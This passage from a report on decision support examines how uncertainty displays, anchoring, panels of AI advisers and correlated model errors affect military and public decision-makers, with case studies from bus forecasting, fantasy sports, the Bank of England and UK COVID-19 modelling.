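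Many commanders would rather be told what to do. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." In the first experiment, correct advice without the odds did not help significantly. In a second, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the 17% rule to some of the players who got the advice, and told others that the advice would pay off over the long run. Neither explanation lowered their average costs or raised their trust, though players with advice did make fewer wrong choices close to the threshold (about 35% against 41%). In a third experiment, with 178 students, players who got both the advice and the odds had average costs of between $1,034 and $1,054 per night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the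 combination works best, but no group in the third experiment saw the odds without the advice, so the odds may account for most of the improvement.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a headquarters. The players were students of about 19 who learned the outcome after every choice, and their probabilities were accurate because LeClerc generated the weather to match them. A staff may get one or two such decisions in an operation, using a machine whose stated uncertainty nobody has checked. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that people can use a probability to judge which way to adjust their decisions when a forecast gets worse, because that follows from the arithmetic as well as from the players' behaviour.

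### One bound pulls, two don't

Players in the frost game also typed their own estimate of the temperature each night. LeClerc used those estimates to exclude careless players and analysed only the decisions and the trust ratings, so the results don't show whether the odds made people's estimates less anchored to the forecast.

In 2011, Joslyn, Sonia Savelli and Limor Nadav-Greenberg tested an idea popular with weather forecasters, that the public mainly needs to know the worst case. In four studies, students made estimates and decisions about high winds and low temperatures. Some saw both ends of an 80% interval, and others saw only the dangerous end, such as the highest wind speed that was reasonably likely. Students who saw only the worst case gave estimates biased towards it, which the researchers interpreted as anchoring. Those who saw both ends did not show this bias.

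In the valley, the 80% interval around 320 runs from about 269 to 371. A screen that displays "320, possibly as many as 371" adds a second anchor above the first. If the section already gives the machine's estimate too much weight, this pushes its own estimate further from the best combined figure of 283. A commander needs the worst case to judge whether one battalion is enough, but people use it instead to estimate how many vehicles there probably are.

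This does not contradict *The Interval Anchoring Effect*, which found that ranges pulled judgments about as strongly as single figures. Two ends equally far from the best guess pull in opposite directions, so they shouldn't shift an estimate away from the middle, but they may still hold it there. Joslyn and colleagues showed that a full interval avoids the bias that comes from showing only one end. That is a good reason to show both ends, but it isn't evidence that an interval keeps people from anchoring on the machine's best guess.

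A worst case can also keep influencing people after it no longer applies. *Weather Warning Uncertainty* reports two experiments in which people watched a sequence of hurricane warnings that included a category 1 and a category 5, the weakest and strongest ratings. People who had seen a category 5 warning generally overestimated the threat, even after later warnings reported that the storm had weakened, though how much they overestimated it depended on the judgment they had to make. These warnings gave categories rather than estimates of a quantity, but they arrived in sequence, as reports do at a headquarters. A section that hears 371 in the morning and 250 in the afternoon may still be influenced by the morning figure.

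### Building and reading a quantile dotplot

An interval gives two points of a distribution, and a commander's threshold will seldom fall on either of them. Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), wanted a picture from which people could read the chance of passing any threshold, small enough to fit on a phone beside several other buses. Their answer was the quantile dotplot, which turns a probability into a number of dots to count. For the machine's estimate of 320 vehicles, it works like this:

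1. Start with the machine's full distribution, here a bell curve centred on 320 with a standard deviation of 40.
2. Choose a small number of dots, such as 20. Each one then stands for a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%.
3. Cut the distribution into 20 slices of equal probability and put a dot in the middle of each. Dot number $i$ goes at $x_i = F^{-1}\left(\frac{i-0.5}{20}\right)$, where $F(x)$ is the chance that the true number is $x$ or lower. The lowest dot lands at 242 vehicles, the next at 262, and the highest at 398.
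4. Stack dots that fall close together into columns, so that the pile is tallest where the true number is most likely to be.

Kay and colleagues spaced the dots evenly by probability because dots drawn at random would form a different picture each time, even when the forecast had not changed.

An officer reads the chart by counting dots. Four of the 20 lie clearly above 350 and a fifth sits almost on the line, so the chance of more than 350 vehicles is between 20% and 25%. The cost-loss threshold of 17% is a little over three dots, so the commander should send the battalion if four or more lie beyond 350. Counting also works in reverse, from an acceptable risk to a value. Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example* explains that a passenger willing to miss 2 buses out of 20 counts two dots in from the left and reaches the stop by the time that dot marks.

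Kay and colleagues tested how precisely people could read such charts. In an online experiment, 541 people, most of them users of the bus-tracking app OneBusAway, each saw predicted arrivals in four kinds of chart and estimated probabilities from them, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. When the true chance was 50%, people's estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots and about 13 with a smooth curve. A chart with 100 dots did no better than the curve, probably because people don't want to count that many. People recognize groups of up to about four objects without counting, and the columns in a 20-dot chart are rarely taller than that.

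So the gain was small. People also found the dots less attractive than the curve, rating them 43 out of 100 against 66. They were more confident in their answers when using the dots, but their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy only with 20 dots. That relation would be useful in an officer who has to brief a commander.

A few people did not want to be shown the uncertainty. Five worried that they would be held responsible for a wrong decision, whereas with a single figure they could "just blame the app", as one put it. A staff officer has stronger reasons for the same worry.

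### Forty buses and ten displays

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, measured the choices people make with probabilities rather than how well they read them. Each of 408 online participants saw one kind of display and decided 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. The payoffs came from a survey of regular bus riders. In one scenario, a participant going to brunch earned 8 coins for each extra minute at home, lost 14 for each minute of waiting at the stop, and earned 14 for each minute at brunch. Someone who reached the stop after 8 minutes and caught a bus that came after 10 earned 64 coins at home and lost 28 at the stop. A participant who missed the bus had to wait for the next one. The coins were converted to real money.

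Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its average payoff across the bus's possible arrival times, as a share of the best payoff available. By the last round, people shown a dotplot of 50 dots got 97% of the best payoff, 5 percentage points more than people shown a single arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 points lower than in the single-time group.

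The next best displays were a cumulative curve and a dotplot of 20 dots. The cumulative curve showed, for each minute, the chance that the bus had yet to come. Such curves suit threshold questions because the answer is the height of the curve at the threshold, though some designers avoid them because the public supposedly finds them confusing. A planning system could draw the same kind of curve for vehicles, and an officer would find 350 on the horizontal axis and read off 23%.

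The familiar interval chart, which showed the 50% and 95% ranges, did worse than the dotplots, the cumulative curve, the smooth probability curves and two of the three text displays. Each text gave a time and the chance that the bus would come then or later. The 99% and 60% versions did nearly as well as the 20-dot plot, while the 85% version was hardly better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a text giving one probability works in some situations and fails in others because readers can't work out other probabilities from it. This is a problem for any system that reports only a standard 80% or 90% range, since the commander's cost-loss threshold will differ from one decision to the next.

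The gap was larger among the worst choices than between the averages of 92% and 97%. The statistical model of the results predicted that in the last round more than 95% of choices made with 50 dots would reach at least 80% of the best payoff, while some made with the interval chart or the single time would fall below 70%. A headquarters probably cares more about avoiding an occasional very bad decision than about a slightly better average.

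However, participants had to learn to use the displays. With the best ones, the average score rose by about 5 points over the 40 rounds, and participants saw after each round whether they had caught the bus. A staff would need similar practice before an operation, on cases with known outcomes. Participants finished the whole experiment in about ten minutes, so the displays did not require long study, but there was no deadline (a later section covers displays used under time pressure).

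The experiment also did not measure anchoring. The researchers did not compare people who saw a late predicted arrival time with people who saw an early one, or ask participants for their own estimates of when the bus would arrive.

### A mark for the average

Bus riders want the machine's best guess alongside the dots or the curve, because they look at the app while walking. When Kay and colleagues tried out designs on 24 people, they concluded that a prominent best guess led people to ignore the uncertainty. They had put the predicted time at the right-hand edge of the screen, where riders could read it without looking at the chart, so they moved it onto the distribution to make riders see both together. This was a design judgment based on informal tests, not an experimental result.

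Fernandes and colleagues made two versions of each display, with and without the most likely arrival time. In pilot tests the versions performed about equally well, so the main analysis combined them. But the pilots had just over 80 participants, and ten displays in two versions each would leave only a handful of people per version. Tests that small could detect a large effect but would easily miss a modest one.

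In a larger test in 2021, Alex Kale, Kay and Hullman showed online participants predictions for a fantasy sports team with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether the player was worth the price. The charts showed the predictions as intervals, smooth curves, quantile dotplots or animated sequences of possible outcomes, each with or without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased both the estimates and the decisions, as one would expect if people paid less attention to the spread and judged by the distance between the two averages. The type of chart that gave the least biased estimates did not give the best decisions.

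The effect was small, so it does not justify hiding the best guess from officers who need it quickly. But it suggests that an uncertainty display loses some of its value when a bold line at 320 makes the rest easy to ignore. The finding also supports the distinction between estimates and decisions, since a display that helps an analyst estimate how many vehicles are in the valley may not be the best one for a commander deciding about a battalion.

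### Ranges that people take for something else

All of these results depend on people understanding what the range describes, and often they don't. Suppose a forecast gives tomorrow's high temperature as 60°F, with a range of 54 to 66. Some readers take 54 and 66 to be the day's low and high. Savelli and Joslyn documented this misreading in 2013 in about a third of the people who saw a picture of such a range. These readers miss the uncertainty altogether and believe the forecast is two exact predictions. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a written statement is less open to this error than a chart.

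The best-known example is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws on its maps to show where the centre of a storm may go. The forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position, large enough to have contained about two thirds of their errors that far ahead over the previous five years, and join the circles. The cone widens because forecasts get less accurate further ahead, but many people think it means that the storm will grow, or that places outside the cone are safe.

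The size of the cone depends more on the forecasters' accuracy than on the storm. According to LeClerc, the Center's predictions of landfall three days ahead missed by about 350 miles on average in the mid-1980s and about 100 miles some 25 years later. The same hurricane would therefore have had a cone more than three times as wide in 1985.

Military maps can cause the same mistake. A shaded area around an enemy battalion's predicted position could mean that the battalion is somewhere inside the area, or that it occupies all of it. An officer who assumes it occupies the whole area might prepare for a dispersed force when the enemy is concentrated in one unknown place. In the valley, readers might take a label of "240 to 400 vehicles" to mean the numbers at the quietest and busiest times of day. Both misreadings are sensible, and the people making them would have no reason to ask for an explanation.

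One way to guard against this is to state the uncertainty in the sentence itself, for example, "There is a fixed number of vehicles, we do not know it, and there is a 95% chance that it is between 240 and 400." The wording is clumsy, but the weather studies suggest that it would prevent a more serious error than most refinements to charts would.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England showed distributions to the public for longer than almost any other institution. From 1996 its quarterly inflation report carried a fan chart, in which past inflation is a single line that spreads out into shaded bands for the future. In the later versions, the darkest band was supposed to contain the true figure on 30 occasions out of 100, and the whole fan on 90. The Bank made the centre of the fan a band rather than a line to discourage people from treating it as a precise prediction.

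In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts. He argued that their conceptual basis was weak, that the Bank could convey the same information more directly, and that they attracted little public attention. He also recommended publishing alternative scenarios beside the main forecast and giving that forecast less prominence.

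The Bank has since moved in that direction. Its 2025 reports kept a central projection and set scenarios beside it, such as one in which inflation proved more persistent and another in which demand was weaker. From November 2025 it also published a fuller account of each committee member's reasoning. Unlike a fan, a scenario gives the reader a cause. A fan around 320 vehicles shows that there could be 400. A scenario can add that there will be 400 if the column on the northern road is real, and an officer can check the road.

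The central figure seems to have kept its influence on readers, though the evidence is indirect. Even while the fan charts had no central line, the Bank printed its central projections in a table, where journalists could find them. Bernanke would hardly have needed to recommend playing down the main forecast if nearly thirty years of fan charts had already done so. When the Bank forecast in August 2025 that inflation would peak at 4%, that was the number most people heard. None of this measures how far the figure changed anyone's own estimate, and economists, companies and trade unions may have good reason to rely on the Bank's forecast.

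Scenarios can also anchor people, because each one comes with a number. A single alarming scenario beside the main forecast is much like the worst-case bound that pulled students' estimates towards it in 2011. The Bank usually pairs a higher path with a lower one, which is closer to showing both ends of the interval. A planning system that gives the commander a scenario of 400 vehicles should probably also give one of 240.

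## Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

A planning system could also show estimates from several models. Seeing 250 and 290 next to 320 might stop an officer from treating 320 as the answer, and the models' mistakes might partly cancel. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use panels of one, three and five AI advisers. In two of the three tasks, three advisers helped more than one. Tsuchiya and Baba detected no further gain from five.

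### Equally good advisers in different numbers

The 348 participants were crowd workers who did the experiment in Japanese. Each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether someone in US census data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, then read the advisers' predictions one at a time, each with a short explanation, and answered again.

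The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a chain of questions about the case. For each task, Tsuchiya and Baba kept 30 to 36 trees that each got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, so every adviser was 70% accurate, but the trees made different mistakes. People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

In the income task, people with three advisers reached 73.7%, against 70.6% with one. In the dating task, the median was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers did not significantly beat one in any task, though the difference in dating was close to significant. With about 30 people for each panel size in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain, and it did not show that five advisers were worse than three.

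Still, people gained much less from the panels than they could have from independent advisers. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five such advisers is right 84% of the time. Trees trained on the same 500 cases are not independent, so the possible gain was smaller, but part of the shortfall came from how people interpreted agreement and dissent.

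### Unanimity and the lone dissenter

The table shows how often people switched to the panel's majority when their own first answer had differed from it, for panels of five.

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser made people significantly less willing to switch in the reoffending and dating tasks. Among people who had three advisers and whose own first answer was correct, only 21% kept it against a unanimous wrong panel in the income task, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

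Most of this is sensible. Five independent advisers who all agree are far more likely to be right than a panel split three to two, so people should follow them more. But people gave too little weight to narrow majorities. When independent advisers are equally good, the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's, so a three-to-two majority should carry as much weight as one adviser. Yet people with a lone adviser switched to its answer 54%, 33% and 43% of the time in the three tasks, well above the rates in the right-hand column of the table. This compares different groups of people, and the trees were not fully independent, but it suggests that seeing the models disagree led people to discard advice they would have used from a single model. Their accuracy did not improve after a three-to-two split, and their confidence fell in two of the tasks.

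For 88 of the 348 participants, the three advisers had faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

In a headquarters the question is usually about a quantity, so answers can differ by degree and an officer can compromise between them, which a yes-or-no question does not allow. These participants had also committed to an answer beforehand. The finding that people take agreement as proof is the most likely to apply there, because it does not depend on the task having two answers.

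### Second opinions, offered or requested

If dissent makes people more sceptical, a system could supply it on purpose. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI model's help. In the first, with 428 people, some also saw another person's judgment of every review. They followed the AI less when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more when it was right, and both changes were largest when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and each decision took longer. In the second experiment, with 516 people, attributing the second opinion to another AI instead of a person made no difference.

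Many dissenting opinions came when the AI was right, so in the third experiment, 336 people could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. Having the option did not slow people down.

Officers would have to use the option, however. Yueyang Liu and Wichinpong Park Sinchaisri tested this with a forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Their 69 participants played a city manager forecasting quantities such as grant applications. In ten rounds they could unlock an extra AI's figure by typing a code within a few seconds. They unlocked it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, and 20 people never unlocked it. When participants had eight seconds to type ten characters,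 31 of 58 attempts failed. The longer codes always came later in the game, so boredom may explain part of the drop. Even so, officers in a busy operations room would probably not read a second opinion behind a slow login.

### Two numbers on the screen

Liu and Sinchaisri used the same game to measure how people combine two machine estimates. Participants typed a forecast, saw one figure from the city's "enterprise AI" and another from a "personal AI", and then typed a final forecast. The researchers had written all the AI figures in advance. Across 138 such rounds, the final forecasts fitted a weighted average with 0.35 on the person's first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI.

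When the enterprise AI was the only source, it had a weight of 0.65, which left 0.35 for the person. Adding another AI left the person's share unchanged and split the rest between the two AIs. The person's share may have stayed the same partly by luck, because the rounds used different tasks in a fixed order. If the result holds, a second model changes the figure people move toward without making them trust themselves more. A section that starts at 200 vehicles and sees an estimate of 320 would report 278. If a second model said 240, the section would report 256. If the second model also said 320, the section would still report 278, but would feel that it had checked the estimate.

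Liu and Sinchaisri then tried to cancel the personal AI's error. In some rounds they set the enterprise figure as far from the truth as the personal AI's, on the other side. If $y$ is the true value and $S_P$ the personal AI's figure, the enterprise AI showed

$$S_E = 2y - S_P$$

so that the plain average of the two was exactly right. Participants did not know about this. Their final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average, against 30.3 with unadjusted advice, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 15.4 better to 4.5 worse.

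The error did not vanish because people kept some weight on their own forecast and did not weigh the two AIs equally. If $x$ is the person's first forecast and $w_0$, $w_E$ and $w_P$ are the three weights, the remaining error is

$$w_0(x - y) + (w_P - w_E)(S_P - y)$$

Suppose the true number of vehicles is 280. The section's own estimate is 200 and the personal AI's is 320, so the enterprise AI shows 240 to offset the personal AI's overestimate. With the fitted weights, the section reports 248. It would have reported 263 if the enterprise AI had shown the true number. The offset made the report less accurate because the section's own estimate was already too low, and the enterprise AI's figure pulled the report down further.

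A more basic objection is that Liu and Sinchaisri based the offset on the true answer, which no headquarters has. If the true answer were available, the system could display it. A system that used its own best estimate instead would show officers a number deliberately shifted away from that estimate, and any officer who found out would have good reason to ignore everything else on the screen.

### Opposing anchors in the laboratory and in court

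Liu and Sinchaisri's participants committed to a forecast before they saw any advice, whereas research on anchoring covers people who had not. *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* reports that people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave answers between those of people who saw only one, but that the first anchor had more influence than the second. Putting a second model's figure beside 320 should therefore weaken the pull of 320, though the order on the screen matters. Three experiments in *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* found that people relied more on a moderate anchor when the other anchor they saw was extreme, so extreme anchors led to less extreme answers than moderate ones did. That would help a staff whose model has produced an absurd number, but it would do little against a plausible error, which is more dangerous.

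Trial lawyers have tested opposing anchors because a jury setting compensation for pain has no market price to consult, and the plaintiff's demand pulls the award towards itself. Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, simulated trials in which the defence ignored the demand, attacked it, or offered a lower figure. According to ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, offering a figure produced awards 43% lower than ignoring the demand and 76% lower than attacking it without an alternative. Jurors did not hold the lower figure against the defendant when deciding liability. ALFA International also lists a 2002 study that found a reduction and a 2006 study that found none.

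Criticising a number may achieve less than offering a competing one. But defence lawyers choose a low figure because it suits their client, and it has an effect whether or not it is fair. A second model's figure will likewise influence officers regardless of its quality, so the value of the remedy depends on how good that model is.

Groups are prone to anchoring too. Whyte and Sebenius (1997) studied multiple anchors in both groups and individuals in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*. More recently, three studies in *The anchoring-bias in groups* found that cooperative groups, which a staff section presumably is, were susceptible to anchors. The anchor influenced each member's own preference early on, rather than distorting what members told each other. Groups resisted better when they had to account for how they reached their decision, which a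 commander could easily require. *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* reports more encouraging results from an experiment on how much stock to order. Participants had several figures to anchor on and tended to choose one nearer the best answer, and groups of three made fewer errors than individuals.

### Why five models may be worth one and a half

All of this concerns how people respond to several estimates. Whether they should respond depends on how independent the estimates are. Let $k$ models each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $k$ variances, each $\sigma^2$, and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each $r\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the sum by $k$, and so its variance by $k^2$, which gives

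$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2 \, \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With $r = 0$ this is $\sigma^2/k$, and the error shrinks towards nothing as models join. With any positive correlation it approaches $r\sigma^2$ instead, and no number of models can reduce it further. For models with a standard deviation of 40 vehicles, the average has these errors:

| Correlation between errors | Three models | Five models | Unlimited models |
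|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 27 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 33 | 31 |
| 0.77 | 37 | 36 | 35 |

At a correlation of 0.6, five models are as good as about one and a half independent ones, and going from three models to five improves accuracy by only one vehicle. The formula also assumes that the models have no shared tendency to estimate too high or too low, which averaging would not remove.

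Correlation also makes the display misleading. The models' estimates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 25 vehicles at a correlation of 0.6, while the average itself misses the truth by 33. An officer who reads the spread of five estimates as a prediction interval will be overconfident, and more so at higher correlations, because the estimates then lie closer together and look more certain.

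### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one public leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picking.

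Kim and colleagues' third test is closer to the problem a staff faces, because the answers were ratings. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how alike the models are, since any quirk in the human ratings counts as an error that all the models share.

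Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three leaned towards yes. Here too the measure inflates the figure, because a sensible forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance must miss by 30 points or by 70, and other sensible forecasters will miss on the same side. Vehicle counts do not have that problem, so 0.77 is best read as a high guess for $r$ in a headquarters. The models are also old by now.

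Newer work gives little reason to expect much improvement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be made with high confidence, but this finding is based on only a few dozen science questions.

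Averaging does help with forecasts, within limits. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averages ten forecasts for each question, after tests in which the gains shrank beyond the first few. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search cut the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, by 6.6%. Under the formula above, that is the gain from ten estimates whose errors have a correlation of about 0.93, so ten runs of the same model were only slightly more informative than one.

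### What makes models differ

Buying models from different suppliers reduces their shared errors, but by less than one would hope. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and a shared architecture added about 8 points on the leaderboard where they could check it. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A headquarters that buys the best model from each of five suppliers may therefore get five similar answers.

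In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models a forecaster should combine when limited to five forecasts per question. They scored all 101 permitted mixtures of five models on 113 forecasting questions. The best mixture used four different models. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, though it ranked only third on its own. Removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose the best mixture on the same questions they used to score it and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

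Averaging a model with a worse but independent estimate can reduce error more than averaging it with an equally good but correlated one. If a model has a standard deviation of 40, averaging it with an equally good model whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with its own lowers the standard deviation to 38. Averaging it instead with an independent estimate that has a standard deviation of 60, such as the intelligence section's own, lowers it to 36, or to 33 with the best weights.

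Giving advisers different evidence probably matters more than running them on different software. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes work in which giving each agent its own share of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving all of them the same material. A staff could base one estimate on overhead images, another on fuel deliveries and a third on intercepted radio traffic. Decoys that mislead all five image-reading models would not affect a count based on fuel. The methods should differ too, as they do when epidemiologists combine models of an outbreak, because there is little reason to expect a language model and a simple supply calculation to share a bias. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes using models' answers to estimate how differently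 the models were produced. A headquarters with records could more simply calculate $r$ from its own past errors.

### Separate estimates or a single average

If the staff has several reasonably independent estimates, it could show all of them or only their average. In the forecasting game, participants who saw both AI figures and added their own judgment missed by 30.3 on average, while the plain average of the two unadjusted figures missed by 25.0. The experiment was small, and the AI figures were more accurate than the participants, but Tsuchiya and Baba note the same pattern in earlier research, where people who choose among opinions rarely beat a simple average of them.

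Mishra, Holstein and colleagues ran the closest test of the two displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 had judged each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate accuracy.

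People treated agreement among the partial verdicts as a clue, although in this experiment it carried no information. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they caught from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Overall accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, which was not significant. Agreement does carry some information in most real panels, so the experiment overstates the harm of relying on it. But the partial verdicts came from asking one model separate questions, and a headquarters with a single supplier might assemble its panel the same way.

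An average alone has the opposite fault of hiding disagreement that the commander may need to know about. Estimates of 240 and 400 vehicles average to 320, and so do estimates of 310 and 330. If the first pair reflects two different accounts of what the enemy is doing, there may be either 240 vehicles or 400, and 320 is the least likely of the three numbers. A reasonable compromise, which none of these studies tested, is to lead with the average, give it an interval based on past errors rather than on the spread of the models' estimates, and list each estimate with its evidence.

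Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement between the models cannot persuade users. That might work for people who use a system once, but officers who used it every day would soon learn that an empty space on the screen means the models agree.

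## Epidemic models side by side in the United Kingdom and the United States

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments repeatedly had to decide how to show several models' estimates to non-modellers. British ministers usually received one combined range. On 31 October 2020 the public saw four separate curves instead, and the highest became the headline. In the United States, modelling teams tried estimating separately, discussing the results and then estimating again.

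### A combined range every week

The British modelling group was the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational (SPI-M-O). It reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers. According to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, SPI-M-O met at least weekly throughout 2020 and grew to around 50 modellers from universities and Public Health England, then the national public health agency.

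Its best-known product was an estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Nobody can observe R directly, so each team inferred it from cases, hospital admissions, deaths or surveys, using its own assumptions.

Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, describe how the estimates became one range. Maishman and several of the others worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, so the method is hardly foreign to the military. Twelve models supplied estimates for up to 12 nations and regions, each with a range. If $\hat R_i$ is the estimate from model $i$, $\hat\sigma_i$ its standard error and $k$ the number of models, the combined estimate and its variance are

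$$\hat R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat R_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\tau^2\right)$$

where $\hat\tau^2$ captures any disagreement between models beyond what their own stated uncertainty would produce.

In one region, 11 models gave best guesses between 0.70 and 0.94, with an average of 0.80. The formula gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. SPI-M-O rounded outward to one decimal place, so it would have published a range of 0.7 to 0.9 with no best guess.

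That interval describes the uncertainty of the average, which is smaller than the uncertainty of a typical model. Three of the 11 models put at least a 5% chance on R being above 1, which the combined interval does not show. The formula also treats the models' errors as independent. Maishman and colleagues grouped models that used the same type of data to test whether sharing data mattered, and no result changed by more than 0.01, but this test would not detect a mistake common to all the models.

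The equal weights are the most useful detail for a headquarters. Like Bates and Granger's formula, the standard method gives more weight to models with narrow ranges. But one model in this region had a 90% range for R of 0.79 to 0.80, and another had 0.44 to 1.14. Maishman and colleagues did not believe that the first estimate was about seventy times more precise. The first model probably left out sources of uncertainty that the second included. Suppose three models estimate 320, 240 and 260 vehicles, with stated standard deviations of 5, 40 and 40. The standard method gives 318, and equal weights give 273. Unless someone has checked the first model's record, 273 is the safer figure.

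### When the models disagreed about direction

*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the weekly routine in 2021. Teams submitted their estimates, government analysts combined them, and the modellers met to explain their results. They dropped a model only if it contained a clear error or behaved in a way that no epidemiologist could justify. A review group then approved the range for publication.

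In late September 2021, models fitted to case counts produced estimates of R between 0.98 and 1.15, which implied that the epidemic was probably growing. Models fitted to hospital data produced estimates between 0.80 and 0.93, which implied that the epidemic was shrinking. Case counts depend on who gets tested, while hospital admissions lag behind infections and can miss spread among the young. Averaging the two groups hides their disagreement, but modellers could look for its cause at the weekly meeting.

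A staff that based one vehicle count on overhead images and another on fuel deliveries would also need someone to ask why the two differed.

Manley and colleagues also recalculated the range with a smaller set of models that government analysts ran themselves. The new range stayed close to the published one as long as the set had more than five models, but the two diverged in July 2021, when the set fell to four models and then two. This comparison tests the range's stability but not its accuracy, because nobody ever learned the true R.

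SPI-M-O gave more detail in its six-week projections of hospital admissions and deaths. Its *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020), dated 28 October, opens with the combined projection. An annex then gives each model's range at two, four and six weeks, beside grey bars showing earlier projections, so that readers could see how those had turned out. This is close to the compromise of leading with the average and listing the separate estimates behind it. The group explained that models diverge over time because small differences in growth rates compound. Three days later, a different SPI-M-O chart was shown on national television.

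### The briefing of 31 October 2020

That Saturday the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second national lockdown for England. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, presented the evidence. One slide showed four projections of daily deaths over the winter if nothing changed, the highest of which peaked at more than 4,000 a day.

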